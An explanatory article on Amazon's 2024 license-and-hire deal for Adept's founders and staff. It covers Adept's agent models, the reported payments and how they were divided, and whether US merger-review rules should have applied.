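# Amazon's 2024 deal for Adept's founders and the AGI Lab it created

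## Adept and Amazon before the deal, 2022 to June 2024

In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive, four other co-founders and most of the staff of Adept, a San Francisco startup that built AI systems to operate office software. Amazon also licensed Adept's technology but did not buy the company. In December 2024 the people from Adept became the core of a new research group, Amazon's AGI Lab. The group made a browser agent called Nova Act, and Amazon closed the lab in July 2026. Before the deal, Adept had raised $415 million in about two years without putting a finished product on general sale. Amazon had far more money but had a reputation for being behind in AI.

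### Foundation models, agents and AGI

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a wide range of data and can then adapt to many tasks. The best known in early 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which writes text. Most foundation models use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions. For example, an agent should be able to add a sales lead to a customer database, while a text model would give the user instructions for adding it.

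Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task and gets a reward if it succeeds, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. This requires a way to check whether the attempt succeeded, which is easier for a filled-in form than for an essay.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, but people use the term loosely. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) describes it as an advanced AI that thinks like a human. Amazon defines it, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*, as a field of theoretical research into software with human-like intelligence and the ability to teach itself. Adept used a more practical definition, a system that can do anything a person can do in front of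 a computer. AGI is also the name of the Amazon organization, formed in 2023, that builds the company's large models, so "joining the AGI team" there refers to joining a department as much as to pursuing a research goal.

Companies could already automate office work in 2022 with robotic process automation. Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) explains that a firm usually hires a vendor such as UiPath, its workers document their workflows, and the vendor supplies custom software to repeat them. Each new task requires more documentation and more custom software. Adept wanted a single model that could operate any program from a plain request. AI companies had been trying to build agents for about ten years by then, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1* pointed out, but the foundation models that had impressed people could produce text or images but could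 not act. The new idea was to train a model on actions using the method behind GPT-3.

### The founders and their plan

Adept's founding team included seven people from Google Brain, Google's AI research group. Most left Google near the end of 2021, and the startup began work in January 2022. David Luan, the chief executive, had led Google's large-model program and, before that, engineering at OpenAI, where he helped ship GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, was lead author of the transformer paper, and Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, was a co-author. At its public launch in April 2022, Adept said that these three had trained larger and larger transformers at Google and found that the models wrote good prose but could do nothing in the digital world. The venture firms Greylock and Addition led Adept's first funding round, of $65 million.

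Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, asked Adept's founders why they didn't build their software at Google. Parmar answered that Google ran its AI research to improve existing products, not to create new kinds. Kahn also described an early demonstration of the software. A user asks for the name and population of every country, and the software pulls them from a database into a table. The user asks for a bar chart, then for only the six largest countries, then complains that the horizontal axis is hard to read. The software tilts the labels without being told how to fix them. The founding post, which Clark (2022) quoted in *Import AI 293*, gave more ambitious examples, such as drawing stairs between two points in a blueprint. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called Adept one bet on how to make large models useful.

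The founders told Tech Brew that they would train the model to use common software with reinforcement learning. They also planned to use data from tutorials, instructional videos and troubleshooting message boards, as well as feedback from users of a test version. Parmar thought office software was a good place to start because so much of the work is repetitive, which makes it easier to define the right result and measure whether the model has produced it.

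In May 2022 Adept's team hoped to have its first customers within a year, and Vaswani wanted very general models, ideally with millions of users, within three or four years. In July Parmar told Kahn that a minimal product would reach customers within months.

### ACT-1 and the $350 million round

Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) introduced the company's first large model that September. ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, worked through a Chrome browser extension. After the user typed a request, the extension gave the model a custom rendering of the visible part of the page, and the model chose an element and an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The model then received a rendering of the changed page and repeated the process until the task was done. Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes a video in which the user asked for a house in Houston for a family of four on a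 budget of $600,000, and the model adjusted the search settings on the real-estate site Redfin until a match came up. In another video, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in the sales program Salesforce.

Adept admitted that it had sped up the videos and that it could make the model much faster. It gave no success rate. ACT-1 was good evidence that a transformer could operate a browser, but little evidence that it could do so reliably.

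In March 2023 Adept (2023) announced $350 million of new capital. General Catalyst and Spark Capital co-led the round, with General Catalyst as the lead investor, and Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture arms of Atlassian and Workday also took part. Two people involved in the deal told Forbes that it valued the company at $1 billion or more, including the new money. Adept had 25 employees, so the round came to $14 million per employee. Forbes attributed its size to the expense of training models that control computers. Luan said Adept would first train powerful models that could do a lot, and later find out how to make them smaller and cheaper. He also mentioned revenue commitments from a handful of partners, but would not say when the public could try the assistant.

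Luan told Forbes that the core of the financing had closed in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT's release set off the rush into AI. Adept therefore raised most of the round with far fewer rivals for investors' attention than it would have faced in any later round.

Adept had also lost two of its best-known people. Vaswani and Parmar, co-inventors of the transformer, left in late 2022 to start Essential AI. According to *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024), the new company pursued a similar idea of transformer-based agents for business. Luan declined to tell Forbes why they had split. Investors had backed Adept partly because of its founders, but these two had left by the time the company announced the funding round.

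### Persimmon, Fuyu and a product in testing

Adept could not buy the model it needed in 2022, so it trained its own, and in the autumn of 2023 it began to publish some of the results. In *Releasing Persimmon-8B*, Elsen, Odena and colleagues (2023) released a text-only language model with about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), under a license that let anyone use it. They wrote that Adept was "not in the business of shipping isolated language models" and that this was an early product of the program that would support its agents. They reported that the base version performed about as well as Llama 2, Meta's open model of similar size, after training on 37% as much data. Their own numbers are more mixed. The base version scored 36.5 against Llama 2's 36.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 24.3 against 36.6 on the trivia test TriviaQA. A version with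 further training on instructions beat Llama 2 on every test except trivia. This was respectable work for a company of Adept's size, though it had little to do with getting agents to operate software.

In October 2023 Adept released Fuyu-8B, which its blog described as a small version of the model behind its product. Fuyu-8B took images and text as input and produced text. Many such models first pass an image through a separate encoder. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* states that Fuyu instead cut the image into patches and fed them straight into the transformer, row by row, with a special marker at the end of each row. The model could therefore accept images of any size, which is useful for screenshots. AI Engineer's *Adept* lists answering questions about interfaces and diagrams, and locating elements on a screen, among its intended uses. It was weaker than some larger models on ordinary questions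 about photographs, scoring 74.2 on one standard test against 80 for the open model LLaVA 1.5. Adept allowed only non-commercial use.

In November 2023, Adept (2023) opened a public demonstration of some of that product, called Workflows. It ran on ACT-2, which Adept had adapted from the Fuyu family of models. Unlike ACT-1, which chose among the elements of a web page, ACT-2 worked from the pixels on the screen and acted through coordinates and keystrokes, so it could also handle software with no usable text version, such as an online map. Users built a workflow in plain language and could watch each step as it ran. Typical tasks were copying figures from an emailed invoice into accounting software, or moving a job candidate to the next interview round.

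Adept warned that Workflows often needed careful prompting and that some sites worked better than others. It said reliability was above 95% for the enterprise customers it worked with directly, but did not define the figure. A business could probably accept a 95% success rate for whole workflows, but if the figure refers to single steps, a 24-step workflow would finish without an error only about 29% of the time.

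Adept then scaled up, and in January 2024 it presented Fuyu-Heavy (Adept, 2024). It ranked the model third in the world among those that handle both images and text, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra. It described those two models as 10 to 20 times bigger. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3, just above the 47.9 of Google's mid-sized Gemini Pro and well below Gemini Ultra's 59.4. Adept made these comparisons itself, but if they are roughly right, a small startup had come close to the leading labs in the skill its agents needed most.

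That took four months of engineering. Image data strained memory and storage, models that train on images tend to be unstable, and good image data was so scarce that Adept had to collect and create its own. Microsoft's cloud division provided the computing cluster. By then Adept had already trained a successor, since the model was unlikely to hold its January ranking of third for long.

### The sale talks and the reason Adept gave

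Sales did not keep up with the research. Adept had its first enterprise customers by November 2023 and was choosing a few more partners for 2024. In June 2024 it still called its customers beta customers, but it also said in a post that MediaPost quoted that its product was running in "mission-critical production environments" and automating workflows of up to dozens of steps. Garfinkle and Goldman wrote that the company had struggled to win major commercial customers.

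The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that by the spring Adept's leaders had discussed a sale or a strategic partnership with large technology companies, including Meta, though a purchase by Meta was unlikely. Meta decided against any tie-up, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*. The talks with Microsoft seem to have gone further. Two sources told Garfinkle and Goldman that Adept had signed a term sheet from Microsoft for something other than a standard acquisition. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the company had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". The two accounts can both be true because, as Siegler noted in *Behold*, such a denial leaves room for hiring the team. Microsoft had done that with another startup, Inflection, in March 2024.

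Adept announced the Amazon deal on June 28, 2024. It wrote that its original plan had been to build "both useful general intelligence and an enterprise agent product", but that continuing with both would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for foundation models instead of to its agents. The remaining company would work only on agents, using the models it already had.

Taken literally, this is a complaint about attention rather than a lack of money. But *Amazon Onboards Adept*, from a newsletter of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board, describes the cost of building foundation models as unsustainable without further fundraising. Siegler suspected that Adept was spending its cash too quickly, but could not tell whether its finances were dire or Amazon simply wanted Adept's people. Adept did not say how much of its $415 million was left.

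The cost explanation is still believable. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, about thirty times what Adept had raised in total, and Adept was trying to train models comparable to OpenAI's. But cost is probably not the full explanation. A startup with strong sales can usually raise money for its next model, but Adept had to ask for more while its product was still in testing and larger companies were moving into the same business.

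### Amazon's AGI organization

Amazon could pay for the computing but had not yet shown a leading model of its own. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the company set out to build a competitive language model that could also revive Alexa, its voice assistant. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) describes this effort as a scramble. In mid-2023 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge of a central team for the company's most ambitious models. Prasad reported directly to Jassy, and almost all the leaders in his organization also came from Alexa.

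The team's big project was a model code-named Olympus. Two people familiar with it told Reuters (2023) that it had 2 trillion parameters, twice the number reported for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, though size is a poor guide to quality. Amazon declined to comment. Until then Amazon had trained smaller models under the name Titan, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also offered models from partners such as Anthropic and AI21 Labs. The same sources said Amazon thought that having its own model would make AWS more attractive to business customers, who go there for the best models available (Reuters, excerpted by OODA Loop).

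Olympus was still unreleased in June 2024, when GeekWire described Amazon as trying to counter the perception that it had fallen behind. Amazon's products included Amazon Q, an assistant for businesses, and Rufus, a shopping assistant, and a new Alexa was on the way. TIME's *Rohit Prasad* said more bluntly that Amazon trailed Microsoft and Google in language models. That judgment seems fair for mid-2024. The clearest sign is that in March 2024 Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, whose models it was already offering to AWS customers alongside its own.

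AWS already let customers build agents through Bedrock, its service for using foundation models. Prasad's organization also had an Automations team that applied such models to workflows in software and in physical settings. Prasad told staff that Adept's technology would speed up Amazon's existing plans for agents that automate software workflows.

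## The June 2024 deal: who moved, what was licensed and who was paid

On June 28, 2024, the day Adept announced the deal, Amazon gave reporters Prasad's memo telling employees about it. GeekWire printed the memo in full. Adept continued to operate under the same owners.

This kind of arrangement is a license-and-hire deal. The press also calls it a reverse acquihire, and Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls it a pracquisition because it is "practically an acquisition". In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer mostly wants the employees but buys the whole company to get them, so it has to pay all the shareholders. In a license-and-hire deal, the large company buys no shares, and whatever the startup's investors get has to come out of the license fee.

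### Who moved

Five co-founders went to Amazon: Luan, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Adept had credited Odena, Nye and Elsen as co-authors when it released Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B, so Amazon hired people who knew from experience how Adept trained its models. Amazon also hired Bryan Silverthorn, who by February 2026 was leading research on training agent models there, according to GeekWire.

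Luan, Adept's former chief executive, led a team called AGI Autonomy and reported directly to Prasad. Most of the people from Adept, including its researchers, reported to Luan. Prasad also gave Luan Amazon's Automations team, which was already working on much the same problem as Adept's researchers and continued that work. Its head, Shiv Vitaladevuni, now reported to Luan. A few product designers went instead to Devices & Services, another part of Amazon, under Mark Yoshitake.

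The number of people who moved is less clear. Prasad's memo welcomed the five founders and "a few other deeply talented team members", and said that "several" people would remain at Adept. Amazon then told GeekWire that around 20 employees would stay. GeekWire had found around 100 Adept employees on LinkedIn, which would mean that four fifths had left, but Adept declined to give its headcount. Five weeks later, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, on the news site Semafor, that Adept still had about a third of its employees.

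The accounts that give a fifth and a third probably differ because they assume different sizes for Adept before the deal. *Flailing AI Startups Seek Licensing Fee/Acqui-Hire Bailouts From Big Tech* (Low, 2024) reproduces an August 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which reported that Luan and some 50 others had moved and about 25 had stayed. That makes about 76 people, of whom a third stayed. Amazon's "around 20" is close to the Journal's 25. The LinkedIn count was probably too high, since people often leave an old job on their profile. The best estimate is that about two thirds of Adept went to Amazon.

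The Adept employees also moved quickly. An Amazon spokesperson told Bensinger (2024), in *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept’s cofounders to bolster AI efforts*, that they had already joined. They avoided the months that usually pass between signing and closing in a sizable acquisition, when the deal can still fall through and staff don't know who they will be working for.

### What Amazon licensed

Prasad listed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and "a few datasets". Adept had already published two of its smaller models, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B. The valuable parts of the license were presumably what Adept had never released, such as Fuyu-Heavy, the data it had collected to train agents, and the software that connected its models to a web browser.

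The license was non-exclusive. Adept still owned its models, could keep building products with them, and could license them to Amazon's competitors, such as Microsoft or Salesforce, without asking Amazon. An exclusive license would have prevented Adept from licensing the technology to anyone else, and such licenses often prevent the owner from using it too. The companies did not publish the other terms, so it is not known how long the license runs or whether Amazon could offer Adept's models to AWS customers.

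On paper, Adept gave up very little, but Hutchinson doubts that the rights it kept were worth much in practice. A startup in Adept's position can license its technology to other customers, but the technology is much less useful without the engineers who built it, and Hutchinson describes non-exclusivity as mainly "a helpful line to offer to regulators". For Adept this seems mostly right. A customer who licensed Fuyu-Heavy in the autumn of 2024 would have received a model from January, with most of the people who could improve it working for Amazon. But the non-exclusive terms did let the remaining company stay in business with its own software, which it could not have done if Amazon had taken exclusive rights.

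Amazon's interest in the technology is also open to question. Prasad expected it to speed up the company's work on agents. But according to Albergotti, Amazon also said it did not regard the deal as an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. The two statements are compatible, since Amazon could want to use the technology without owning it. Albergotti thought that Adept had three assets (its people, its enterprise sales business and its models) and that Amazon wanted only the people. AI models go out of date quickly, and Amazon would have to build much larger ones than Adept's anyway.

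If so, Amazon could simply have offered the people jobs. Albergotti says it paid a license fee because Adept's founders didn't want their backers to lose money, especially as founders like them may need investors again for another company. Hutchinson gives a legal reason: directors have a duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and investors could sue a board that let the whole research team leave without getting anything in return. If part of the money is a license fee, the board can defend the transaction as a genuine sale of intellectual property rights, and investors who have been repaid have less reason to sue. Both reasons probably applied to Adept, and they help explain the size of the fee.

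### What Amazon paid

Amazon confirmed in June that it would pay a license fee but declined to disclose the terms. All the figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters that August.

On August 2, Albergotti was the first to report that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would "roughly recoup" the $414 million they had put in. Adept's founders arranged for the investors to be paid out of funds from Amazon, which did not pay them directly. Some of Albergotti's sources said that Luan oversaw the process.

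These two numbers add up to $439 million, which is roughly an upper limit on what Amazon needed to pay the company. Adept still had cash from its funding rounds, and any of it that went to the investors reduced the amount Amazon had to supply. Calculating the actual payment would require knowing Adept's bank balance.

A few days later, the Journal reported that the license fee was about $330 million, which was enough, along with Adept's remaining cash, to pay back the investors. *New AI deal*, a New York Times article by Griffith and Metz that same month, cited three people with knowledge of the deal who said the fee was at least $330 million, with much of it going toward the $414 million. They also said that Amazon had offered a $100 million retention bonus to the Adept employees who joined. Companies usually pay such bonuses only to people who stay for an agreed time.

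Together these reports give a rough idea of how much cash Adept had. Suppose the $330 million went to Adept, the investors got all their money back, and $25 million was what the company had left at the end. Then Adept's own cash before the deal was about

$414 million + $25 million − $330 million = $109 million.

If Amazon instead paid the $25 million on top of the license fee, the estimate is $84 million. Both figures are approximate. If "roughly" means that investors fell 5% short, the estimate would drop by about $21 million, and a license fee above $330 million would lower it further. Any debts Adept had to settle would raise it.

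Still, the estimate gives some idea of how badly Adept needed money, a question its announcement left open. If the company had $84 million to $109 million left in June 2024, it had spent $305 million to $330 million in its first 30 months, or between $10 million and $11 million a month. At that rate the rest would have lasted eight to eleven months. It would probably have run out sooner, because spending tends to rise as models get bigger. So Adept would have had to raise a large round within the year, although it was not about to go bankrupt. The need to raise money fits its statement that it did not want to spend its attention on fundraising. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that building the technology had cost more than the founders had expected. The Journal also reported that Luan and his team approached Microsoft and Salesforce that spring about buying the company.

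The license fee and the full retention bonus total $430 million, or $455 million if the $25 million was a separate payment. This excludes salaries and any stock that Amazon granted the new employees, which could be large. But Amazon may not have paid the whole bonus, because some of the founders left early. The deal probably cost Amazon more than $400 million, which is less than half of Adept's last valuation.

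The license fee also does not appear to have been based on the value of the technology. The Journal put the cost of building a large language model of the kind Adept used at more than $100 million. Amazon paid around three times that for non-exclusive rights to models that were already aging. Amazon was behind, and may have paid some of the premium to save time. But the fee was also about what Adept needed, on top of its own cash, to repay its investors and keep a small company running. It looks very much as if the two sides worked backward from the amount the investors had put in.

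### How an ordinary purchase would have divided the money

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays all shareholders the same price per share, whether they are founders, engineers or investors. Hutchinson notes one standard exception, which is that venture investors normally hold preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference". This entitles them to get back what they invested before anyone else gets anything. Adept's terms are not public, but its investors very likely had at least this preference.

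If Amazon had spent the same money on buying Adept outright, its $430 million and Adept's estimated $109 million would have made a total of $539 million. The investors would have taken the first $414 million, and the founders and employees would have split the remaining $125 million in proportion to their shares. In the actual deal, the investors also got about $414 million, but $100 million of the rest was for the people who joined Amazon and $25 million was for the company they left behind.

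| | License-and-hire deal | Purchase for the same total |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | About $414 million, and they keep their shares in Adept | $414 million |
| Founders and staff who moved | $100 million in retention bonuses, plus jobs at Amazon | Most of $125 million, depending on their shares |
| Staff who stayed | No reported payment; $25 million for the company | A part of the $125 million, depending on their shares |

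On these assumptions the unusual structure cost the investors nothing. It mainly moved money from one group of employees to another.

The investors would have done better only if someone had been willing to pay much more for Adept. Even a $1 billion sale would not have helped most of them. Investors in the last round had paid $350 million for at most about 35% of the company, so they would have broken even. The earlier investors, who had put in about $65 million when Adept was worth far less, would have made a good profit at that price, so they could feel most disappointed with a refund. Hutchinson argues that late investors generally suffer most in license-and-hire deals because early ones may still gain, but neither group gained at Adept.

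There is also no sign that a $1 billion offer existed. Meta had turned Adept down, Microsoft denied wanting to buy any part of it, and the approach to Salesforce did not lead to a sale. PYMNTS's *AI Firms' Big Tech Deals Leave VC Investors in the Cold*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, describes the investors in Adept and two similar startups as back where they started. That is a poor result for a venture fund, which needs a few large wins to pay for many losses. Albergotti reported that Adept's investors were unhappy, though he pointed out that they could have lost everything. He thought they would keep quiet, because a reputation for complaining makes it harder to get into the next deal.

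According to Albergotti, Adept's ownership did not change, so its investors seem to have been paid while keeping the shares they would have lost if Amazon had bought the company. Hutchinson mentions dividends and share buybacks as the two ways to pay investors in such deals, and unchanged ownership fits a dividend better. If Adept had succeeded with its smaller business, its original investors would have profited.

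The founders and employees who moved probably did well, but their gains are hard to compare with those of sellers in a purchase. If Amazon had divided the $100 million equally among 51 people, each would have received almost $2 million. It almost certainly did not, and there are no reports of what Luan or the other founders got. Taxes would have favored a purchase. Hutchinson cites the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky, who found that in an ordinary acquihire the money engineers get for their shares counts as a capital gain, which the United States usually taxes at a lower rate than pay. A retention bonus counts as pay, and employees must stay to receive it, whereas a seller in a purchase can usually keep the money for vested shares and leave. But buyers in ordinary purchases also commonly set aside bonuses for key staff.

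The people who stayed at Adept fared worst. Griffith and Metz wrote that the employees left behind in such deals don't share in the financial rewards. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, told them that everyone involved in building a company deserves a reward, and that Silicon Valley would find it hard to survive if people weakened this principle. The investor Matt Turck complained of "a messy structure" that divides founders, employees and investors. Adept's remaining staff kept their jobs, which a buyer might have cut, but their shares were now in a company without its founders or most of its researchers. Former employees who still held shares had the same problem, and a purchase would have paid both groups.

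Investors can often veto a sale of the company, but Hutchinson points out that a license-and-hire deal does not usually trigger that right, because legally the company has sold only a license. At Adept, Luan was negotiating with a future employer while still responsible for the investors' money and for the staff who would not be going. A founder who sells a company and stays on to work for the buyer has a similar conflict of interest, but then every shareholder gets a price for the shares. Adept's investors and remaining staff had to rely more on Luan's goodwill and on both sides' wish to avoid a lawsuit. The investors got their money back on that basis, but the staff who stayed had no comparable power to cause trouble.

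### Adept after the deal

Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten remained head of product. According to The Org's *Zach Brock*, an online career profile, Brock had joined Adept only in June 2023, after two and a half years as an engineering manager at Meta. Before that, he was an early engineer at the payments company Square and co-founded Common Networks, a wireless networking startup that raised over $35 million. Weingarten had also run a company. Ramirez-Camara guessed from the announcement that Adept would also stop training foundation models (*Adept announced it will undergo substantial restructuring and refocus its business strategy*), and the Journal confirmed this in August.

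Adept was left with about 25 people and, if Albergotti's figure is right, about $25 million. Because it had no large models to train, that money could have paid for the team for two or three years, even without much revenue. Albergotti thought Adept might still build a business by selling to enterprises and using open-source models alongside its own, although the company would be worth far less than before.

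In August 2024 Adept published a post about its main remaining product, Adept Workflow Language. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* describes it as a scripting language for the web. A user writes a short program that can query the model about what is on the screen, store the answer as a variable and use it to decide what to do next. The language hides a web page's underlying code, so the user doesn't have to know how the site is built. Users can combine fixed commands with looser instructions in plain English, for which the model makes a plan and adjusts it after each action. Adept's examples moved information between PDFs, email, spreadsheets, payment systems and sales programs such as Salesforce.

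This was a sensible product for a company that could not train a better model. If a model makes mistakes on long tasks, a customer can get more reliable results by scripting the fixed steps and leaving only the variable ones to the model. But it was also a retreat from Adept's original idea that a plain request would be enough, because customers had to write scripts again, though easier and more flexible ones.

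Adept seems to have published nothing after its August 2024 post, which was still the newest on its research page in October 2025. rokosbas' *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, a newsletter from February 2026, found that the website still loaded and the product still existed, but that the blog was inactive. The latest check, by the AI product directory AI Agent Store on August 8, 2026, found that Adept's website offered articles and a way for businesses to get in touch, but no sign-up page, documentation or prices.

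There are no reports of new funding, named customers or new models at Adept after the deal. By August 2026 Fuyu-Heavy, the last model it had presented to the public, was more than two and a half years old. Adept may have had a modest business that outsiders couldn't see, since a company that sells custom software to a few large customers has little need for a blog or a price list, but there is no public evidence of one.

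## Whether the deal was a merger in disguise

If Amazon had bought Adept, the two companies would have had to notify the US government and wait before the deal could close. As it was, Adept's staff had already joined Amazon when the public heard about the deal. Critics suspect that companies use license-and-hire deals mainly to avoid review. Whether Amazon had to report the deal is a separate legal question from whether the deal harmed competition.

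### What companies have to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large acquisitions. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) explains that Congress passed the law because regulators found it much harder to pull two companies apart than to stop them from combining.

The companies first work out whether one of them is acquiring something the Act covers, mainly shares or assets. If so, they work out its value, which for assets is the price or the fair market value, whichever is higher. In 2024 the Act applied only to deals worth more than $119.5 million. The government adjusts this figure every year, and Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) gives it as $133.9 million from February 2026. In 2024, deals worth more than $478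 million qualified regardless of the companies' size, while smaller deals above the minimum qualified only if the companies were large enough. If a deal passes these tests, both sides must file a notification and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. During that time, the agencies can let the deal through, ask for more information or prepare to fight it in court.

The deal would have passed the size tests easily. The reported license fee of about $330 million was almost three times the minimum. A software company also needed at least $23.9 million in assets, and Adept probably had more than three times that in cash alone. So Amazon's duty to file depended only on whether it had acquired anything the Act covers.

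A company doesn't own its employees, so a rival that hires them hasn't normally bought an asset. A license is less clear-cut. Under their 2017 guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department treat an exclusive license much like a sale, but Amazon's was non-exclusive. Fridman adds that regulators have mostly counted tangible assets such as land and machinery, and an AI startup has few of those.

The 2017 guidelines let regulators treat a license as exclusive if it is exclusive in practice, even if the contract is worded otherwise. That would have been hard to argue about Adept, which went on offering agents that ran on its own models.

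Under the FTC's rule against avoidance, the agencies can also judge a deal by its substance if the companies arranged it to escape filing. The FTC rarely uses this rule, but in 2019 it sued Canon and Toshiba over the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba had sold all the voting shares for $900 to a company set up to hold them, and at the same time had sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle, less than a thousandth of the price. The case is not a close match for Adept, because Canon was going to end up owning the subsidiary, and there is no sign that Amazon ever planned to own Adept.

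### The FTC's inquiry and Amazon's answer

In July 2024, within weeks of the deal, the FTC asked Amazon for more details about it. Reuters reported the request in *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*, citing a person familiar with the matter. Albergotti then confirmed that the agency had sent Amazon a list of questions. The questions are not public, but the FTC probably wanted to know whether Amazon was trying to get around the disclosure rules. A source had told Reuters that the agency wanted to know this about Microsoft's similar deal with Inflection, which it was already investigating.

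The FTC's inquiry was informal. Such an inquiry can end without any public announcement, or it can grow into a formal investigation, in which the FTC can legally require a company to hand over documents, and then into a lawsuit. People familiar with the inquiry said it was at an early stage and might not go that far, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon’s AI Hiring of Adept Executives Is Under US FTC Scrutiny* (2024). A lawsuit could seek fines for a missed filing or challenge the deal as harmful to competition. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) points out that US enforcers can challenge deals that companies didn't have to report, so Amazon could still face a competition lawsuit even though it had avoided the waiting period.

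No outcome of the FTC's reported inquiry is publicly known. In February 2026, GeekWire wrote only that the agency had reportedly examined the deal in 2024. After that long, the most likely explanation is that the FTC dropped the matter, but it has not said so.

Amazon declined to comment on the inquiry. Its statement that it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology does little to settle whether the deal was a merger, because the Act also covers buying part of a company's assets, which a buyer can do without wanting the rest.

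A related defense is that Adept had already changed direction, so Amazon took nothing the startup still planned to use. The claim came from Adept's announcement, not from Amazon. It would be a good defense if Adept had given up on building large models before its founders looked for a new employer. But the change of direction and the founders' departure look like a single decision, because Adept announced its new direction on the same day as the deal and had been promoting Fuyu-Heavy as one of the best models in the world only five months earlier.

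### The case that Amazon acquired Adept in substance

Fridman, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, makes the fullest legal argument that regulators should treat license-and-hire deals as acquisitions. Fridman starts from the idea that an AI startup's most valuable asset is what its staff know. Antitrust agencies already treat know-how as an asset when they approve a merger on condition that the companies sell part of the business. In one such order, which involved the food distributor US Foods, the FTC defined business information to include employees' unwritten knowledge. Fridman reasons that if one company can sell such knowledge, another can buy it, and that hiring most of a research team is one way to do so.

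The other part of the argument is that a company that only wants to hire people has no need to pay their old employer. Fridman cites licenses for AI training data that cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and notes that the largest up-front payment for a drug license, as of 2018, was $240 million. Data and drug licenses are only rough comparisons for AI model licenses, but Amazon's reported fee was more than a third higher than the drug record.

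Fridman suggests that regulators consider the price, how many people move, whether those who stay can still compete, and whether the large company takes over the startup's earlier work. The Adept deal fits all of these criteria fairly well. About two thirds of Adept's staff moved, including five co-founders, and Adept stopped training large models. Its work also continued at Amazon. Luan later said in an interview that his group's approach to training agents there "came from what we did at Adept".

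Adept doesn't fit Fridman's claim that these deals have all targeted successful companies, not failing ones in need of an exit. The company was short of major customers, would soon have needed new money, and had already been looking for a buyer.

The legal theory is also untested. Fridman acknowledges that it goes beyond the agencies' current understanding of an asset, and that no order of this kind has defined employees themselves as assets. The closest precedent is an FTC rule that counts certain transfers of drug patent rights as acquisitions, even when the original owner keeps a limited right to manufacture. A federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2015, relying on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine on June 28, 2024, the day Adept announced its deal. The FTC would now find it harder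 to defend a similar rule for AI companies.

### The case for taking the deal at face value

Albergotti finds it plausible that the deal was what the companies said it was, with Amazon hiring the people it wanted and the license fee sparing Adept's investors a loss. Albergotti argues that if regulators try to stop such deals, they will either discourage people from working where they want or make investors more cautious, and that neither would help innovation.

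He is right that the freedom to change jobs matters, and the FTC has defended it. In a 2023 statement, which Albergotti quotes, the agency warned that powerful companies might try to lock in scarce AI engineers, and said that talented people should be able to move freely. But requiring companies to report a deal does not ban anyone from changing jobs. Fridman would leave ordinary hiring alone and require a filing only when a large payment to the startup comes with a mass departure. Regulators might then approve the deal.

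This defense is also in some tension with itself. If the money was mainly meant to satisfy Adept's investors, it was in effect the price of getting the team out of Adept on good terms, which looks a lot like the price of an acquisition.

Luan defended the deal in August 2025 in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath's interview with him for The Verge. He argued that people want far more intelligence than anyone can supply, so it is "perfectly rational" for companies to build the biggest computing clusters they can and bring the best researchers together to use them. By his count Adept had raised $450 million, which he agreed was now "chump change". He expected each of the main research problems remaining before AGI to require a cluster costing at least $10 billion. He said these rising costs were one of his biggest reasons for going to Amazon. He did not want to turn Adept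 into a company that sold only small models to businesses, or one that set up agents on top of somebody else's model.

This explains well why Adept's researchers wanted to work for a much richer company. It also helps Amazon on the question of harm, because a startup that can't afford the next model will not be a serious rival for long. But Luan's argument would justify an ordinary merger just as well, so it doesn't explain why the deal took a different form. Heath asked whether Amazon would simply have bought Adept without antitrust scrutiny. Luan replied that he couldn't speak to the motivations behind the deal's structure, and joked that he would rather be remembered for AI research than for inventing a type of deal.

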